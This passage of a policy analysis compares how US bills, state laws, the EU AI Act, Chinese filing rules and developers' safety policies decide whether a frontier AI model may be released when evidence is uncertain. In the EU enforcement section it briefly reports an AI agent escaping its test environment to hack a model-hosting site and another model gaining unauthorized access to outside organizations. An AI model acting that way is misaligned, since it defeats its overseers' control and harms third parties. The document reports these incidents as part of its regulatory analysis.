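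Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of its text with language from SB 53, which California had adopted that September. She signed the bill after its sponsors agreed to amendments along those lines. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, does not ban releasing a dangerous model. It still requires developers to publish a safety plan and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

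The ban would have let New York sue under the RAISE Act over the danger of the model itself. Under the final text, the state can sue only over what a company published, reported or failed to do under its own plan. Even with the ban, the act would not have been a licensing law, since the state would still have had to sue and prove that the risk was unreasonable.

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt and followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened. It makes the largest companies disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. A large developer must follow the plan it publishes or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. It can change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer thus has a burden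 of production toward the public, but it chooses its own standard of proof.

| Text | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or accept further duties |
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Have a protocol that provides "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model with such a risk |
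| SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Not release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
| RAISE Act, final | Publish a safety plan and follow it |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on published safety plans and notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models. Published plans are cheaper to comply with than licensing and easier to agree on. They also give outsiders new evidence, but they leave the decision to release a model entirely with its developer.

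### Tests without a passing mark

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, the same day that Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would have to set up the program within 90 days of enactment, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

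The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, although the program looks like an approval system. A developer that takes part and hands over what officials ask for may release its model even if the tests go badly. So the developer has the burden of production, but nobody has the burden of persuasion. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so officials might be able to delay a release by asking for more material.

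The results would instead help Congress write a permanent law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a system of federal oversight based on the test results. The bill's text on congress.wiki also calls for options to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Testing first and choosing a standard later is reasonable when nobody knows where to set it. But in the meantime, officials could find that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to stop its release.

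A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Benefits against catastrophic risk

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The relevant part of a 269-page discussion draft became the bill in seven weeks, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*.

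The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an explicit standard for sufficient safety. A developer's precautions must "ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

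This test is close to the threshold B / (B + H) from the earlier licensing example. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A model that would bring society $50 billion if safe would pass if the chance of catastrophe was below 4.8% (50/1,050), and one worth $500 billion would pass if it was below 33% (500/1,500). This arithmetic is right if the only aim is the best average result, but few people would accept a one-in-three chance of disaster in exchange for a very useful model. The NRC's "adequate protection" standard avoids this result because it leaves benefits out.

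The size of the benefits will also be hard to establish, and the developer has an incentive to forecast large ones. A sensible rule would count only the benefits a new model adds to those of existing models, because society loses only these if the developer has to wait, but the bill does not specify this.

The definition of harm changed during drafting. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a privacy think tank's analysis of the earlier discussion draft, points out that the draft, unlike the state laws, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July bill added that condition, so if criminals used a model to kill 60 people in 60 separate attacks, those deaths would not meet the definition.

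Private assessors, rather than the government, would apply the test. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. This assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for internal deployment. The default would be release, because the assessor would not approve individual models and a developer could release a new model as soon as it published a report on the model's risks.

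The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing its assessor access or not reporting how it will respond to the findings, but not for failing the test itself. A company that cooperated fully but did little about the findings might owe nothing, unless Commerce used its power to write rules on when corrective action is required.

The assessor has more to lose, because Commerce would have to revoke its license if a model it had verified turned out to fail the test, unless the assessor could show that it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This is a clever use of the burden of proof because it gives the assessor a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. But the bill weakens that incentive by protecting assessors from most lawsuits. People injured in a catastrophe could recover money from an assessor only by proving willful misconduct with "clear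 and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the definition of a frontier model among the bill's weaknesses. The definition depends on the amount of computing used in training, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models more efficiently, those models could fall outside the law.

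### Stopping a model for 45 days

The July bill does give the Commerce Secretary one way to stop a model. The Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
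2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and sometimes sooner if there has been a hearing.
4. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order only by making a new finding on the current facts.

If the Secretary does nothing, the order expires and the model can return, which is the opposite of the default under the June controls on Anthropic's models. The Secretary would also have to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order, give the developer the information behind it and notify Congress within three days.

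At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase or use the more familiar "preponderance of the evidence", so the standard could be low. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also runs the hearing and decides whether the evidence for the Secretary's own order is adequate.

A developer that loses can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the burden then moves to the developer to persuade a judge that the Secretary acted unreasonably. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it. Commerce could therefore impose and lift an 18-day shutdown like Fable's before it had to decide anything at a hearing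 or a court could consider the evidence.

The power also fills only part of the gap left by the benefits test. In the example with a 1% threshold, a model with a 5% chance of causing great harm fails badly, but the Secretary might struggle to show that the danger was imminent. Such a model could stay on the market despite a critical report from its assessor.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have given Anthropic a good argument against the June letter, though perhaps not a winning one. A future Secretary could cite the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick reportedly did, and argue that the restriction was unrelated to catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

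### The December bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills proposed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in what happens if the regulator is unsure.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Hashim and colleagues report that it has no binding federal safety standards and still relies on independent verification organizations. Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revision, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

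Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a developer that had not persuaded the regulator would have to wait. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. It would also change that approach by ending developers' legal right to release a model without an answer from the government.

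Outside verification organizations would provide the evidence, as under the FRONTIER Act. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The monitors' value would depend on how much access they had and who could dismiss them.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them internally or externally. Officials would not have to rely on what a company chose to submit or on an assessor it hired.

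The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a proposal under which models would have to meet government safety standards and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy said the aim was to make companies show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. This is a burden of production. Whether the developer also has the burden of persuasion depends on what happens in a close case. If the Secretary has to act to block a release, the model would go ahead while the Secretary is undecided. If the model has to meet a standard first, it can be held back until somebody confirms that it does. The draft includes both rules, and its sponsors should make clear which one governs when the tests are inconclusive.

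The draft would cover development as well as release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body, could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability does not depend on fault, an injured person would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Under SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard, carelessness would have been the central issue.

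The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, it would have to justify stopping a model largely without the standards and evaluators the draft is meant to provide.

### Asking a judge

ARI instead favors requiring the government to go to court to stop a model. The government would bear the burden of persuasion, and delay would disadvantage it, because the company could keep selling its model while the judge considered the case unless the government obtained a temporary order.

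The advantage is that an independent person would examine the government's evidence before a lasting ban. Anthropic had no such protection in June, and a developer would get only a limited version of it under the July FRONTIER Act. A judge could also check political favoritism. But courts may be slow and unfamiliar with the technology. The FDA needed almost ten years to carry a similar burden with ephedra, though courts can rule on an emergency request within days.

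How heavy the burden would be depends on what the government has to prove. Before a catastrophe happens, it is close to impossible to show that a model will probably cause one, but it is easy to show that a developer skipped a required test. ARI (2026) also called for such requirements when it joined other organizations in a letter asking the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" written by the government instead of by AI companies, as well as independent audits. A court could act quickly if the standards were clear, but if the law imposed only a general duty to be safe, the default would protect almost any model whose dangers were in dispute.

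| Law or proposal | If the government does nothing | Who has to persuade whom to stop or allow release | Standard | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (law) | Release | No power to stop a model for being dangerous | Developer's own plan | None for release |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Release | State has to persuade a court | Unreasonable risk | None for release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release, if the developer takes part in testing | Nobody | None | No deadline for tests |
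| FRONTIER Act, July | Release | Commerce has to justify an order at its own hearing | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| MONITOR Act | No release | Developer has to persuade the regulator | Regulator's approval | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Depends on how the standards apply | Developer has to meet standards; Commerce can block | Government-set standards | Most rules start after 18 months |
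| ARI plan | Release | Government has to persuade a court | Binding federal standards | Set by the court |

### State law as a bargaining chip

Many companies want one federal rule in place of many state ones, so legislators can offer to override state law in exchange for stricter federal duties. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

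This can be a good trade if the federal rule is strong, but if it is weak, states lose the power to set a stricter default and get little in return. ARI and its allies urged senators to set a minimum that states could exceed. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Developers have drafted legislation too. In October, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than existing law did. This was awkward for Anthropic, which had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Part of this criticism also applies to the July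 FRONTIER Act, because its exclusive procedure would take away powers that officials might otherwise use. Whether this reduces safety depends on how useful those doubtful powers would have been and whether the new procedure works quickly enough to replace them.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July and was still pending there, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Of the three December bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

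## Rules for releasing AI models in the European Union and China

A company can release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union without asking permission, and the European Commission has to act to stop the release. In China, a company has to pass a government review before it offers a chatbot to the public, although the rules call this a "filing". European law covers large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the Chinese review mostly tests what a model will write.

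### Presumptions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models present "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough to do large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. Because of this presumption, the Commission does not have to prove that each new model is dangerous before the duties apply.

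The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold or the company learns that it will. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so the notice may be due before training is finished. The company can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". Good safeguards don't count, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk rather than as proof that there is none.

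The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and they remain in force if it does not respond. If the company wins, they end only on the day the company is notified of the decision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act had no equivalent provision. A company that disagrees with its designation has to wait six months and then give new reasons.

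### Release without approval

A company whose model poses systemic risk must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The company does not have to wait for regulators to respond before releasing the model. Most of the relevant companies have promised to follow a voluntary code for meeting these duties, according to the European Commission, though Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not follow the code must show that its own methods are adequate.

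Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), a company sends the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts the model on the market. The report contains all test results relevant to the systemic risks, random samples of the model's answers, and the company's justification for considering those risks acceptable. If the company used no independent evaluator, it has to explain why.

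The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent the AI Office an interim version and the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The interim version includes the justification but may omit the test results, so people could be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees them.

The code is stricter after a model is released. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must also finish a new risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines its earlier justification.

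The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include downloads, access over the internet, and internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Open models with systemic risk are not exempt. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Act's second presumption helps companies. The scholarly note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that a company benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the law if it follows a harmonized standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A regulator who thinks the product still breaks the law then has to show why. A company can also rely on the voluntary code for general-purpose models to demonstrate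 compliance, but following it does not create the same presumption.

The presumption matters most for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Makers must assess these systems against the Act's requirements before selling them. They usually do this themselves, so the rules seldom amount to government licensing. But without finished standards, each company has to work out alone what the requirements mean and cannot rely on the presumption.

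The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. In July 2025, according to Dawn, European technology firms and some large American ones were pressing the European Commission to slow down, but it resisted. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, still opposed a delay in September (MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*), but the Commission proposed one in November.

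The amendment took effect in July 2026 and moved the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the Commission had said the changes would help businesses and avoid stifling innovation. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the official explanation that standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Both accounts are probably true. The standards were late, but lawmakers could have let the duties begin and told regulators to be lenient. Instead, they moved the dates, so companies benefit from a delay that their own experts can prolong, because those experts help to write the standards.

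The amended Act limits that incentive by setting fixed dates for the duties to start, whereas the Commission's proposal had tied the start to the readiness of the standards. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the postponement did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### Powers to restrict or recall a model

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access, and that a formal dialogue usually comes before any order.

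Before requiring a company to reduce risks, the Commission must find a "serious and substantiated concern" in its own evaluation of the model. But under the Act, a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission therefore has to make the case for stopping a model, but until a court decides, it is uncertain how strong that case must be.

The European Commission can act on less evidence in an emergency. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie" breach of the AI Act, meaning one that appears likely at first sight. The provision sets no time limit, while the July FRONTIER Act sets a limit of 45 days. The company could sue, but the order would normally apply in the meantime. The regulation also lets officials ask for as much access to a model as the company's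 own employees have, including access to its weights, and have the company turn off logging so that it cannot watch the tests.

So far the Commission has used the mildest of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. They asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and risks a fine only if it ignores that too.

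Two incidents in the summer made the security questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

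Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission holds that the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have little power over a model that escapes from a laboratory, even though it could recall a less capable chatbot over a paperwork breach.

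The EU's access to models has improved since the spring, when the Commission met with Anthropic several times but could not get access to Mythos. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped, but Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos by June, before those powers began.

The AI Office has few staff for this work. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Understaffing there leaves models on the market, unlike at EPA, where it keeps new chemicals off. The Commission had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall by early December 2026.

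### China's filing before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI in July 2023. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice, this requirement covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

China's default became stricter in practice than in the written rules, not weaker. The interim rules refer to 2022 rules on algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after launching its service and officials have 30 working days to process complete documents. In that text, the filing looks like a notification. But the regulator built a separate and more demanding review for generative AI, and companies wait for it to finish before they launch.

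The review usually goes like this:

1. The company tests its model and submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. The provincial office of the regulator checks the documents and tries out the model.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator, which reviews it again and may send it back with questions.
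4. If the national regulator is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a simpler registration with the provincial office. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 filed services, 238 of them added that year, and 105 registered apps. The number of filed services passed 700 by the end of 2025. The long list is evidence that the system is not a ban, but the regulator does not publish how many applicants gave up or are still waiting.

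### What the Chinese tests measure

China's national standard GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025, sets out how companies should test their models. It is formally a recommendation, but an applicant who ignored it would find it hard to get approval. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. A company has to build three banks of questions and test its model on random samples from them.

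| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. Without these questions, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything political. Few other safety rules set numerical limits on both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. American and European rules for AI models contain no comparable pass marks, so a Chinese company knows much better what it has to prove.

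These pass marks suit harms that are individually small, such as an insulting answer, but would be far too loose where one successful request could cause serious harm. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and each rewording of the request has an independent 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%, unless the company cuts the user off first.

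The standard does not require a company to measure whether its model can help build such a weapon, break into computers or evade human control. An earlier version, from February 2024, told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but set no test for these behaviors. Officials may run tests they don't disclose, but judging by what is public, a model could pass the Chinese review and still have the hacking abilities that led the US government to restrict Fable.

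### Research, internal use and open weights

The interim rules exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing under these rules.

Publishing a model's weights is not clearly a "service" either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, anyone could download them. A business that uses them to run a public chatbot in China has to file for that chatbot, but the review comes after the weights have spread. People who download the weights can also remove the controls on content. Within a month, Perplexity, an American company, had retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid and published the retrained model.

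This gap is easier to understand if the rules are meant to control what the Chinese public reads, because a file on a foreign website reaches few people in China. The gap would be backwards if the rules were meant to prevent catastrophic misuse.

### Waiting times and looser rules

The regulator's lists give the date of each filing but not the date of the application, so outsiders cannot calculate an average wait. The available evidence is anecdotal. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons, consulted its peers, and passed on the second attempt, and that the whole process took months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, but the rules took effect only in mid-August, so the five-month gap includes time other than the review.

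Approval may also be delayed for reasons unrelated to a model's content. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China had stalled because of the trade dispute with the United States. If the report is accurate, officials could hold up the application without refusing it or giving a reason.

China did most of its loosening before the rules took effect. The April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment for every generative AI product offered to the public and held companies responsible for ensuring that output was true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version narrowed the assessment, added the exemption for research and internal use, and called for "effective measures" to improve accuracy. The lighter registration for apps built on filed models reduced the burden further.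 The regulator kept its review of new public chatbots, the requirement that matters most for political control.

### When the regulator has not answered

| Situation | While the regulator is silent | Who has to persuade whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU: company disputes that its model has systemic risk | Duties apply | Company has to persuade the Commission |
| EU: release of a general-purpose model | Model can be on sale | Commission has to justify stopping it |
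| EU: high-risk system, from December 2027 | Maker can usually sell after its own assessment | Regulator has to show a breach, if the maker followed a harmonized standard |
| China: new public chatbot | Chatbot stays offline | Company has to persuade provincial and national officials |
| China: research, internal use | Use can continue | Nobody |
| China: publication of weights | Release can generally go ahead | Nobody, in practice |

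Suppose a company finishes a very capable model in March, submits everything that EU and Chinese regulators require, and hears nothing until September. Its customers in the EU could have used the model for those six months, but in China the company would still be waiting to release its chatbot, as it would with a new model in the United States under the proposed MONITOR Act. However, the company could have published the model's weights in March in either the EU or China, and by September neither regulator could get them back.

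## Developers' own release rules and the evidence they can offer

Where the law lets a company release a frontier model without permission, the company's own safety policy determines what happens if tests are inconclusive. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

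The defaults in these policies are private, so the company that bears the burden of proof also judges whether it has met it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. A company can also rewrite its policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but Anthropic (2026) addresses such laws through separate documents and calls its main policy voluntary.

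### Claude Opus 4 and the rule-out test

In 2025 Anthropic relied on rule-out tests, in which a developer tries to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability and applies stricter safeguards if it fails to do so. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, applied if a model reached that threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

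Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to trigger this default. It did clearly better on key tests than Anthropic's previous model, so the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not found the model dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic released the model with these stricter safeguards and reserved the right to remove them if later tests were reassuring.

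The safeguards included classifiers that check requests and answers for help with such weapons, and rewards for outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, because the files are so large that a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft.

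This default preserves much more of the model's benefit than refusing release does. The classifiers use some extra computing power and occasionally block harmless requests, but customers still get the model. If safeguards reduce a model's benefit by a fiftieth and work perfectly, they are worth applying at about a fiftieth of the risk that would justify keeping the model off the market. EPA has a similar middle option of allowing a new chemical with restrictions.

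Anthropic could follow its rule partly because it had the safeguards ready, but it had also just narrowed one of them. On May 14, shortly before the release, it dropped the requirement that its ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main weapons danger came from many users getting past the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That is plausible, but a company that changes a standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion.

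Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

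Tests of whether models can automate AI research had the same problem. On February 10 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold, but wrote that ruling out that a model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

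Under a strict rule-out default, a company must add heavier safeguards each time it fails to rule out a capability, until the rule requires safeguards it cannot provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found it "currently not possible" to secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. If the rule had required that level of security, the company would have had to stop. Anthropic replaced the rule two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision.

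### When a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) takes competition into account. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking. For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI may lower its release requirements if another developer releases a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It then has to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that comparison. The company reasons that a reckless release elsewhere raises the risk to everyone and limits how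 much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. By its own account, its earlier policy had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did, although a footnote in the 2024 version allowed an exception much like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it promises to delay a more advanced model in only two situations:

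- Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

In the first case, Anthropic would wait until it could make such an argument itself or no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it would wait until its precautions were at least as good as its competitors'.

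Both promises depend on good evidence about other companies, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. If it cannot tell how close its rivals are or how careful they have been, it has no duty to delay, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. OpenAI's exception has the opposite default, because the company keeps its original safeguards unless it can confirm what the rival did.

| Policy | If tests are inconclusive | If it is unclear what rivals are doing | Company's reason |
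|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards | Safeguards stay | Develop protections before they become necessary |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety group can order deeper tests | Safeguards stay | A rival's release limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Company assesses the risk, publishes its reasoning and decides | No duty to delay | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |

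Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company also cited inconclusive tests and a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety.

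Holding back a model, like holding back large drones, prevents little harm if customers can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. That is a sound reason for an exception, but the company that benefits from the exception also decides whether it applies, and every leading developer can point to a rival as justification. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival still lets it lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the market.

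The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, a research institute, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It is now impossible to know whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because the company changed it before it became hard to keep.

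### A threshold met in advance

A difficult case soon arose under the revised policy, involving its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic considers the threshold met if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and if the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's improvements were worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled year's would be worth an 81-fold increase.

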